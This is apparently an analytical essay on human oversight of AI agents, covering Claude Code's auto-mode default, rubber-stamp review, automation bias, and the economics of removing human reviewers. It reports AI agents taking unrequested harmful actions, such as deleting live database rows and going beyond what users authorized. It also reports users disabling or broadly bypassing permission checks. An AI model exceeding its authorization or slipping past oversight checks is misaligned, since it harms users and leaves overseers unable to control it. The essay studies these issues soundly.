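Other figures from the study suggest that people gave the models less autonomy than they could handle. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, without the jumps we would expect at each new model release if capability alone determined how long the agent worked. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. So it seems a default could have changed people's behavior even with the same model.

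Many Claude Code users had weakened its approval system by the summer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approved 97% of permission prompts. As of June, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to pre-approve some commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks bypassed.

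Trębacz and colleagues found similar behavior at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". One person had set a rule that always let Codex start another copy of itself with full access.

### How the default changed

Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a preview for teams that chose to turn it on. Its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), called the existing default "purposefully conservative". At launch, Anthropic aimed auto mode mainly at people who were already skipping the checks. It wrote that switching would arguably be a step backward for someone who carefully reviewed every action, because the automatic check sometimes lets a dangerous action through.

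Auto mode became available to all users on July 10. On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed the change that day. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code could prompt them once about switching.

Business customers got auto mode as the default later. On September 23, Claude Code still started in manual mode for companies on the Enterprise plan and for customers using outside cloud services. By November 24, auto mode was the built-in default on every plan for people working in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, except at organizations with Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

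Anthropic defended the change on grounds of safety as well as convenience. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Most testers approved it, while the automatic check blocked most of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code to lose, or more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them.

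Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't show which mode had more serious harm overall, because the system may have flagged one mode more often. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, for example, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode (3 × 2.4% = 7.2%, versus 6.3%).

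People also chose their own mode in these sessions. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, where mistakes do more damage. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would look worse even if both ways of reviewing worked equally well. The results are a reasonable argument against relying on tired users to catch dangerous commands, but we can't infer from them how much harm the new default prevented.

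### Did users or Anthropic decide?

The quarter of sessions that started without checks is good evidence of demand, because these users had to find an option with an alarming name and turn it on. Anthropic could not have made them review anything by keeping manual mode as the default. Auto mode would give their agents less autonomy, because it restores a check.

The remaining three quarters are harder to interpret. Some surely wanted to approve actions themselves. Others may not have known about the alternatives or considered full access too risky. Many had pre-approved so much that they saw very few approval prompts in manual mode. When Anthropic changed the default, it chose a mode for everyone in this group who had never set a default themselves.

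Anthropic also decided which options people had. Before March 2026, someone tired of clicking through prompts could write rules, set up a sandbox or turn off the checks. The sandbox took effort to configure, and the other two options could remove nearly all supervision. OpenAI's users were in a similar position, according to Trębacz and colleagues. People who chose full access evidently disliked constant prompts, but they may still have wanted some supervision. They might have preferred automatic review if a developer had offered it sooner.

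According to its documentation, the new default, auto mode, also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, a change most users hadn't asked for. In February, Anthropic had described these questions as an important kind of oversight and found that Claude asked them more often than people interrupted it. Claude's most common reason for pausing was to let the user choose between approaches. A programmer who is happy to stop approving file edits may still want to make those choices.

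Users seem to care more about such choices than about individual commands. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of this difference is expected because people who ask for a plan expect to revise it, and they reject it to tell Claude to keep planning. Still, a default that required approval for every plan but few individual commands might leave people with more influence than manual mode does, with fewer interruptions.

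High use among the companies' own employees is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could reflect enthusiasm, the default or both. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone there uses auto mode, but it is the default inside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that most of the text OpenAI's staff process with the Codex desktop app comes from automatic review, though a settings file that OpenAI published for its own use of Codex turns automatic review on. OpenAI's figure also gives extra weight to long tasks, which process more text and which people are most likely to leave running.

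### What research on defaults would predict

Defaults have large effects on many other decisions. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies with about 74,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. As a rough illustration, if half of people choose an option when they have to opt in, an effect of this size would mean about three quarters keep it when they have to opt out.

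The results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, fewer people chose an option when it was the default. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Anthropic's new default should be strong by this standard, because the company announced it with evidence that auto mode was safer than manual review.

We should be careful about applying the average to coding agents. Many familiar defaults concern decisions that people rarely revisit, such as whether to join a pension plan. A programmer in manual mode may see dozens of approval prompts a day, each a reason to reconsider the setting, and can switch with one or two key presses. Manual mode should therefore be a much weaker default than automatic pension enrollment.

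In Claude Code's manual mode, many approval prompts include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. When a user approves a plan, the first option offered usually starts auto mode too. But when auto mode is the default, Claude Code shows a notice the first time it applies, then mostly leaves the user alone. Users are therefore probably less likely to switch away from the new default than from the old one, even though either switch takes seconds. If so, the number of people who left manual mode is a poor guide to how many will leave auto mode.

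This would make developers' defaults more lasting when they increase delegation than when they slow it. Many people will eventually turn off a default that keeps interrupting them, but one that delegates for them can last because nothing in their daily work prompts them to change it.

### How to measure the effect

The staggered change allows a partial test of the default's effect. During late August and most of September, people on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode while Enterprise users still started in manual mode. Anthropic could compare how much each group's delegation changed over those weeks. A new model or growing familiarity might explain an increase in both groups, but if only Pro, Max and Team users delegated more, the default would be the more likely cause.

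The groups differ in other ways, though. Enterprise users often work under company rules, and their administrators could turn on auto mode early. Anthropic also stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the automatic check's computing a week before it changed their default, so some people might have switched because the feature had become free.

A randomized test would solve most of these problems. The developer could randomly assign new customers to start in manual or auto mode, with the same prices, models and instructions. It would have to assign whole organizations together, because colleagues share settings and advice. It would also have to keep counting people who stopped using the product. Otherwise, if people who disliked manual mode quit, those who remained would seem content with it.

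Suppose that after 100 sessions, 80% of the customers who started in auto mode were still using it, and 30% of those who started in manual mode had switched to auto. If nobody chose a mode just to defy the default, about 30% of customers would use auto mode and 20% would use manual mode whichever they started with, and the other 50% would keep the default. If the difference between the groups nearly disappeared after a year, the default would only have delayed users' switch to the mode they wanted.

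The test should measure more than the selected mode, including how many plans people reject, how often they change the agent's course and whether they give it larger tasks. A person in manual mode who approves everything has little influence, while a person in auto mode may still rewrite the plan and interrupt the agent. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode in companies submit about 25% more code changes for review, but people who choose auto mode may already have been more productive. Random assignment would also show whether auto mode causes the increase.

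### When there is nobody to ask

Many businesses connect their own software to the model through a programming interface, or API, instead of using agents through a chat window or a coding tool. In September 2025, the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, classified 77% of API use as automation, compared with about half of the conversations in the Claude chat app. The Index counts use as automation when the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, whether or not this replaces a worker.

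Both groups used the same family of models, so the gap doesn't come from what the AI could do. It reflects both product design and customers' choices, since each product makes one kind of use easier and attracts customers who already want that use. A company that wants to process ten thousand invoices overnight will choose the API, while someone who wants to discuss a cover letter will open the chat app.

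In the February study, 73% of Claude's actions through the API appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, though Anthropic regards this as an upper bound. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise agents least on the tasks where agents make the most decisions.

A cautious default works differently when another program starts Claude Code, because there may be no person to answer a permission prompt. Recent versions use manual mode unless the customer has chosen another mode. Claude Code then blocks any action that needs approval, unless the customer has approved it in advance or built a way to handle such requests. The customer therefore has to decide how much to delegate before the work begins. Anthropic's default can make businesses think about that decision,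 but a business that wants full automation only has to make it once.

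## When does a human in the loop stop influencing decisions?

A company that doesn't want full automation can require a person to approve what the AI proposes. But if the same decisions would take effect without that person, they are rubber-stamping, which means approving an AI system's decisions without review that could change them. Rubber-stamping can be hard to recognize, because careful reviewers also approve most of what they see.

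### Why an approval rate proves little

Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. A careful reviewer refuses exactly those 30. A careless one reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, which catches about one bad request (3% of 30) and blocks about 29 good ones. Both approve 97% of requests. The careless reviewer is worse for the company than no reviewer, unless one bad request does more damage than 29 wrongful refusals.

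Claude Code users also approved more than nine in ten permission prompts. That rate alone could mean that users were careless or that the agent rarely proposed anything bad. Anthropic learned more by showing paid testers a dangerous command, and most of them approved it.

Employers can plant known errors in the same way. If a company adds 20 errors to the 1,000 requests, the careful reviewer should catch nearly all of them, and the careless one will probably catch at most one. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, since someone who notices a wrong date may still miss a wrong diagnosis.

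Time per case is easier to measure, but it mainly identifies the worst reviewing. A reviewer can't read a medical file in a second, but may also keep it open for ten minutes without reading it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. It also warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

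The most direct test of a reviewer's influence is to compare outcomes with and without the reviewer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then let them change their answers after seeing the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so CORA appears to have helped them.

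But the study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions. The physicians kept their correct answers in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, but gave wrong final answers in 67 cases where it was right. They therefore influenced the decisions, but on balance made the results less accurate than CORA's own. A company that wants both human influence and accuracy has to measure them separately.

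### Too many cases and too little time

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software, which was much simpler than today's AI, compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of approved tests and procedures and flagged mismatches. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

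At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes each. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said it had created the system to speed up payments.

The doctors also lacked independent information. Cigna refused to pay for one man's $350 blood test because it considered the test medically unnecessary. The test had found a vitamin D deficiency, and an outside doctor who read the medical record later decided the test was justified. A reviewer who sees only the software's output cannot discover such a mistake, however long they look at it.

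Employers can also penalize people for reviewing carefully. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed denials recommended by nurses, not software. Day found that one nurse had recommended denying an ultrasound of the neck when the patient had injured a hip. Cigna put her on a plan to raise her productivity score and warned that it could fire her if she failed.

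Day said that colleagues kept up by pasting in denial text that the nurses had already written. Cigna replied that it forbids rubber-stamping and that denials take longer than approvals. If Day is right, agreeing with the nurse took much less work than disagreeing. AI that drafts both a decision and the reasons for it could create the same shortcut, so developers have some influence over whether it arises. But Cigna set the targets and tracked the doctors' speed.

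### Officials who rarely overrule a score

In most of Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be attacked again. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, and the software rates the risk from negligible to extreme. Officers can change the rating but keep it about 95% of the time. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from this that Spain is leaving the decision to an algorithm.

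The 95% figure can't prove that, for the same reason the 97% figure can't in the example above. Officers also influence the rating through the answers they enter. But other evidence suggests that careful review is often difficult. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) cites a police union as saying that in some places one officer works with more than 100 victims.

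Of 98 women who were later killed and whose ratings appeared in judicial reports, 55 had been rated negligible or low risk, which gave them little protection. That is 56%, compared with about 83% of active cases, so the software does seem to identify some of the danger. Spain's Interior Ministry also credits it with helping to reduce repeat attacks.

Judges are supposed to be a separate check on the police. In 2016, one refused a woman a restraining order, citing her negligible VioGén rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Because the police and the judge both relied on the rating, the judge was a weaker check than an independent reviewer would have been. Spain announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025 (*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, The New York Times, 2025).

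From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), many staff treated the software's result as final, while others treated it as one part of their assessment and sometimes changed it to suit the person in front of them. So a developer can give staff the ability to overrule the software without knowing whether they will use it.

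### Automation bias

People with enough time to review an automated suggestion can still accept it when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow bad advice or to miss problems the system didn't flag. Allianz's pet insurance software, for example, sends uncertain claims to staff. If it is confident but wrong about a claim, nobody will notice unless the claim turns up in a sample check or the customer complains.

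*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the results show how people respond to advice they think is from AI but don't measure how often a real product would mislead them.

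People trained to evaluate AI answers critically can still be misled by them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training on language models diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Physicians whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%, while those with unaltered recommendations scored 85%. All the physicians had the training, so we can't tell whether it helped.

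Other results are less alarming. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was good, so the rate isn't comparable with the radiologists' results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that fit their work, while many of the others used paid online workers, who had little reason to be careful. Professionals may therefore do better than some experiments suggest, provided their employer rewards care.

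Chanda and colleagues' study shows that providing sources can make automation bias worse. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no source that supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source did. These are small numbers, but the difference is large. Sources also made physicians much more likely to accept good advice. Showing an AI's evidence, as Unger and Narayanan's "white box" agents do, therefore gives reviewers something to check, but it can also make them less likely to check it.

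### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the parts of a job they can, then leave a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they rarely use, and they find it hard to keep watching a machine that almost always works. A more reliable machine therefore leaves the person less prepared for the rare cases in which they are needed.

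Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse, and summarize their view as "oversight degrades the overseer." Users have to pursue their own goals while they approve the agent's actions, judge its accuracy and anticipate side effects. The agent produces plans and logs faster than anyone can read them. Users get tired of approving actions and stop paying close attention. They also do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

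Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems, which may create a feedback loop that Bainbridge's machines didn't have. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could make such summaries more common and careful review even harder.

This is plausible but still mostly a hypothesis. The evidence that AI agents damage people's skills is recent and partly self-reported. One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize a series of actions. But people do seem to adapt somewhat. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, even though they gave it more autonomy.

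### When users are their own reviewers

When someone asks a chatbot for personal advice, only that person can reject the advice. *Who's in Charge?* used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, and for ones in which users handed Claude moral judgments or decisions involving their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development.

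The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that conflicted with their values. These users often showed signs of regret. Some had sent a message that the AI wrote and said afterward, "it wasn't me." Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

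A high rating, like a high approval rate, is therefore weak evidence that someone exercised judgment. But we can't conclude that the AI harmed most of these users. People often have good reasons to take advice, and the study's data rarely show what they did next. The study also covers only Claude, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

If developers trained AI directly on such ratings, they could reward it for taking over people's decisions. The researchers chose between responses using a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which ones people prefer, and this neither increased nor reduced the behavior much. So the feedback loop isn't inevitable, but ordinary training won't necessarily prevent it.

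### Who gains from a nominal reviewer?

A nominal reviewer can protect a company from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator gets the blame, even one who had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, similarly told The New York Times that people credit the system when it succeeds and blame poor human monitoring when it fails.

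Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question. Paying a claim would often have been cheaper than reviewing it carefully. Batch signatures let Cigna put a doctor's name on each denial without paying for much of the doctor's time. The former executive who led work on the system said it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars." Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so.

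Developers benefit too when they make users responsible for checking the AI's work. Mitchell and colleagues complain that companies tell users to catch mistakes but give them few tools to do so. But institutions don't always escape blame. In 2020, the family of the woman the Spanish judge refused to protect won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk properly.

### Can better design make review real?

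Agudo and Mitchell's group both recommend that people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. But the physicians who used CORA had answered first and still gave up correct answers. Without a comparison group that saw CORA's answer immediately, we can't tell how much answering first helped them. The AI also saves little time this way, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. A company could instead require reviewers to answer first on a random sample of cases, which would also show how often they disagree with the AI.

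Deliberate pauses are less burdensome. An agent could ask the user what assumption an approval depends on, or require them to verify something before it takes a step that is hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when corrections took extra effort. This suggests that designers should avoid making refusal harder than approval, for example by letting users approve with one click but requiring a written reason to refuse.

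Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, which may make developers hesitate to add pauses. Pauses also can't make up for a lack of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make people follow wrong advice more often, but it did make their estimates less accurate when they followed it.

Other remedies depend on the employer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks, rotating staff between tasks and having people practice their work without AI. These are sensible responses to fatigue and fading skills, but the paper doesn't estimate how much they would help. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, which shows that skill matters, but they had built theirs through years of work, and occasional practice might not preserve it. Employers could also stop rewarding reviewers for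 speed, but they would lose some of the savings that led them to automate.

### When is no human step safer?

Some tasks may go better without a human reviewer. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI helped physicians, but the physicians with AI didn't clearly outperform AI alone.

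These trials used written cases, in which someone had already gathered the facts. With a real patient, a doctor has to decide what to ask and notice what the patient leaves out, much as a police officer does before VioGén can produce a score. Automated reviewers also make mistakes. In one test, Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized.

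Still, if AI is more accurate than people and they can't tell which of its answers are wrong, requiring a person to approve every case adds delay and false reassurance. People might have more influence if they checked random samples, heard appeals and changed the system when they found errors, rather than approving thousands of invoices a day. Allianz's automatic pet insurance payouts already work roughly this way.

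Accuracy isn't the only reason to keep a person involved. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments are limited partly because they need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. An official who approves every routine case for twenty years might still refuse an unlawful order. Until then, the official would look useless on a test that counts caught errors. But an official who has seconds per case and can't see the file probably wouldn't recognize that an order was unlawful, and one who could lose their job for working slowly might not dare to refuse it.

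## Would market demand remove the human whatever developers chose?

A human reviewer costs money, so an employer has a reason to drop the review once an AI system makes few enough mistakes. If most employers would do that, a developer that builds its products around people would mainly lose customers to one that doesn't. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, hold an extreme version of this view. In October 2025 they called the choice between agents and assisting tools "a false choice", arguing that developers can only decide whether to hasten full automation or leave it to others.

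### The case for inevitability

One argument that market demand would remove the human whatever developers chose comes from the history of technology. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, someone usually finds the next step. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminum. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminum. By the same reasoning, if one developer refuses to build AI that replaces workers, another will build it.

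Famous cases don't show how common independent discovery is. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who considered it the normal pattern in science. But (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports much lower estimates by Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation. He tentatively puts simultaneous discovery at 2–3% of scientific discoveries, and the chance that someone reinvents a given invention within a decade at perhaps 8%. However, New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* concludes that it is relatively common for ideas we know will be big. AI agents clearly belong in that group, and several large companies are already building them, so one company's refusal to build them would be unlikely to prevent them.

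But inventing something doesn't determine how people use it. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. AI that can do whole tasks already exists, so the dispute is now about whether its buyers will keep people involved.

Barnett and colleagues recognize that societies have restricted some technologies. They think nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so they don't consider it a real test. They conclude that restrictions fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

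This makes the outcome less certain than their title suggests. If a claims handler with an AI assistant settles claims almost as well and as cheaply as AI alone, the pair is a close substitute for full automation, much as gas is for nuclear power. By their reasoning, society could then restrict full automation of that task fairly easily. If AI alone is ten times cheaper, society probably couldn't. The answer probably differs from task to task.

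The economic part of Barnett and colleagues' argument is that products that replace people can scale further than products that assist them. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean faster, but every room still needs a person. A company with a thousand cleaning robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without employing any cleaners. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist people while its abilities are limited, and then to replace them in virtually every job.

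### Why tools might turn into agents

The essayist Gwern makes a more detailed economic case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives answers and leaves the action to people, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. An agent AI takes the action itself. Gwern argues that people want advice only as a way to get results. For example, a driver who asks for a route wants to reach the destination and would be happy not to drive.

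Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people who weren't grandmasters let programs do most of the playing, and won by choosing well among the suggested moves. As the programs improved, the same kind of human involvement went from valuable to harmful. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing opening moves in advance.

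Chess supports Gwern's argument unusually well because the board contains all the information a player needs. A doctor, by contrast, can notice something that nobody entered in the patient's file. But where the records do contain everything relevant, as with many routine invoices, we should expect work to change much as chess did.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can learn by acting. AlphaGo, an AI that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It became superhuman only after it began to play against itself. An AI that can run experiments or choose which data to study will similarly learn more than one given a fixed set of examples.

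This is a good argument about how to train AI, but it doesn't settle how to sell it. An AI that learned by acting can still ask for approval when it works for a customer. Claude Code can run on the same model whether a person or an automatic check reviews its actions. Gwern argues that agents can't be worse than tools, because an agent can always do a tool's job by giving answers and taking no other action. That also means a developer can build an agent and leave a person in charge of it.

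Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. The essay's reading list includes an opposing view by Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

### How much does a person slow the work down?

We can work out how much a person limits an automated process with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Gwern applies to human oversight. Let h be the share of the original working time that must stay with a person, and suppose AI does the rest s times as fast. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of:

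1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a job takes ten hours and a person must still do two of them, so h is 0.2. If AI does the other eight hours ten times as fast, the job gets done 3.6 times as fast. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the job gets done 4.8 times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, the job still takes at least two hours, so it can never get done more than five times as fast (1 / 0.2).

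An employer gains more by removing the person as AI gets faster. If AI works ten times as fast as a person, full automation would do the job 2.8 times as fast as the version that keeps a person involved (10 / 3.6). If AI works a hundred times as fast, full automation would be about 21 times as fast. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where firms compete to trade within fractions of a second. If a person caused half the delay in each decision, the firm could at most double its speed, however fast its AI was, and faster rivals would take its trades.

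Most work isn't a race of this kind. Allianz's Project Nemo already gets claims to an employee within minutes, and few customers would switch insurers to save a few more minutes. A company that wants to settle more claims can also hire more reviewers. The company's main problem is cost, because if a person must still do a fifth of the work, the labor cost per claim can't fall below a fifth of what it was, even if the AI is free.

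Developers can reduce the human share of the work below that fifth. If a better display of the evidence cuts the human part of the ten-hour job from two hours to half an hour, h falls to 0.05 and the maximum speed rises from five times to 20 times the original. Keeping a person involved then causes much less delay, but the shorter review must still be able to change the decision. Cigna's batch signatures were inexpensive for the company but achieved very little.

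### When would an employer keep a reviewer?

An employer that cares only about its own costs should pay for a review if the errors it prevents cost more than the review itself:

d × p × L > c

| Term | Meaning | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of cases the AI gets wrong | 2% or 0.5% | Developers, by improving the AI |
| d | Share of those errors that the reviewer catches | 0.5 | Developers, through what the reviewer sees; employers, through time and training |
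| L | Employer's loss from each error | $1,000 | Courts and regulators, through damages and fines |
| c | Cost of reviewing one case | $5 | Developers, by making review quicker; employers, through wages and staffing |

If the AI gets 2% of cases wrong, each review saves an average of $10 (0.5 × 0.02 × $1,000) and costs $5, so the employer keeps the reviewer. If a better model gets only 0.5% wrong, each review saves $2.50 and still costs $5, so the employer saves money by dropping the review, even if the developer never wanted to remove anyone. A review's average savings equal its cost at an error rate of 1%.

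A developer that wants to keep people involved can help reviewers catch more errors, but the benefit is limited. At an error rate of 0.5%, even a reviewer who catches every error saves only $5 per case, which just covers the $5 cost of review. At 0.1%, the same reviewer saves $1. If AI keeps getting more reliable, better oversight features can delay the point at which review costs more than it saves, but they can't prevent it unless the cost of review falls as fast as the error rate.

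However, employers can choose to review only some cases. Suppose the AI with the 0.5% error rate can pick out the tenth of cases it is least sure about, and these contain 80% of its errors. The error rate among them is 4%, so each review saves $20 on average and costs $5. In the other nine tenths, a review saves only about 56 cents. The employer would keep people for the uncertain cases and automate the rest, roughly as Allianz does with pet insurance. On these numbers, market demand would remove most human review, but not all of it.

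The rule also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they overturn 1% of the correct ones, at a cost of $300 each, the $10 saving at a 2% error rate falls to about $7. In the later years of advanced chess, the harm from such mistakes seems to have exceeded the benefit of human review.

Courts and regulators can reverse the result by making errors more expensive. If each error costs the employer $3,000 instead of $1,000, review is worth its cost again at an error rate of 0.5%, because it saves $7.50. But many errors cost the employer much less than they cost the victim. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies $1,000 claims and has to pay only when the customer appeals. If 5% of customers appeal, as Cigna expected, the insurer loses an average of only $50 per error. Even at an error rate of 2%, a review would save it only 50 cents, so it has no financial reason to keep the reviewer,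 although it would keep one if it had to bear the full loss.

The rule leaves out society's interest in keeping human influence. Everyone may benefit if some officials can refuse unlawful orders and enough people can still do the work without AI, but the employer receives hardly any of this benefit. We could add v, the benefit to society of each human review, and keep the reviewer whenever d × p × L + v > c. In the example with the 0.5% error rate, v would have to be more than $2.50. Nobody knows how to measure v, and for a vet's invoice it may be close to zero. But even if v were $10, employers would ignore it unless customers or the law gave them a reason not to.

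### Whose demand counts?

The people who work with AI usually don't decide whether to buy it. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks that people do on computers. After considering how much they enjoyed a task and whether automating it might threaten their job, workers rated how much they wanted AI to do the task completely, on a scale from 1 to 5.

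Workers' average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, so a good deal of the demand for automation comes from them. In 69% of the answers that were at least moderately favorable, workers said they wanted more time for high-value work. Only about 7% of tasks averaged at least 4, and only about 6% averaged 2 or less. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3.

Workers also rated how much they would need to collaborate with AI on each task, from not at all to essential. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 45.2% of occupations. Fifty-two AI experts then rated the same tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the rest, about a quarter.

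Shao and colleagues treat these ratings as a measure of what workers want, but they asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". Someone who doubted that AI could do the task would choose a high level even if they would happily hand it to an AI that could. In interviews for the study, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI. Their most common concern was AI's accuracy and reliability (45%), followed by losing their job (23%). Better AI could therefore weaken the preference for partnership. But more accurate AI wouldn't change workers' greater reluctance to automate tasks they enjoyed.

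To see where investment was going, the researchers matched companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator to the tasks they might automate. The average number of companies per task hardly depended on how much workers wanted the task automated, and in 41.0% of the matches, workers had shown little desire for automation. Investors seem to have paid little attention to workers' wishes.

*From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that surveys of this kind mostly ask what workers want AI to do. They don't show what happens once an employer deploys it. An employer can automate a task its staff enjoy, or keep them doing one they would gladly give up. Workers who object can leave or avoid using the software.

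Consumers can at least choose for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents at work and in everyday life. Many said in their own words that they wanted AI to do much of the work while a person kept some oversight or the final say. So Gwern is too quick to assume that people care only about results. But people who expected to save money wanted more automation, so some of those who prefer to have the final say would probably give it up for a lower price.

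### When the more profitable product is less productive

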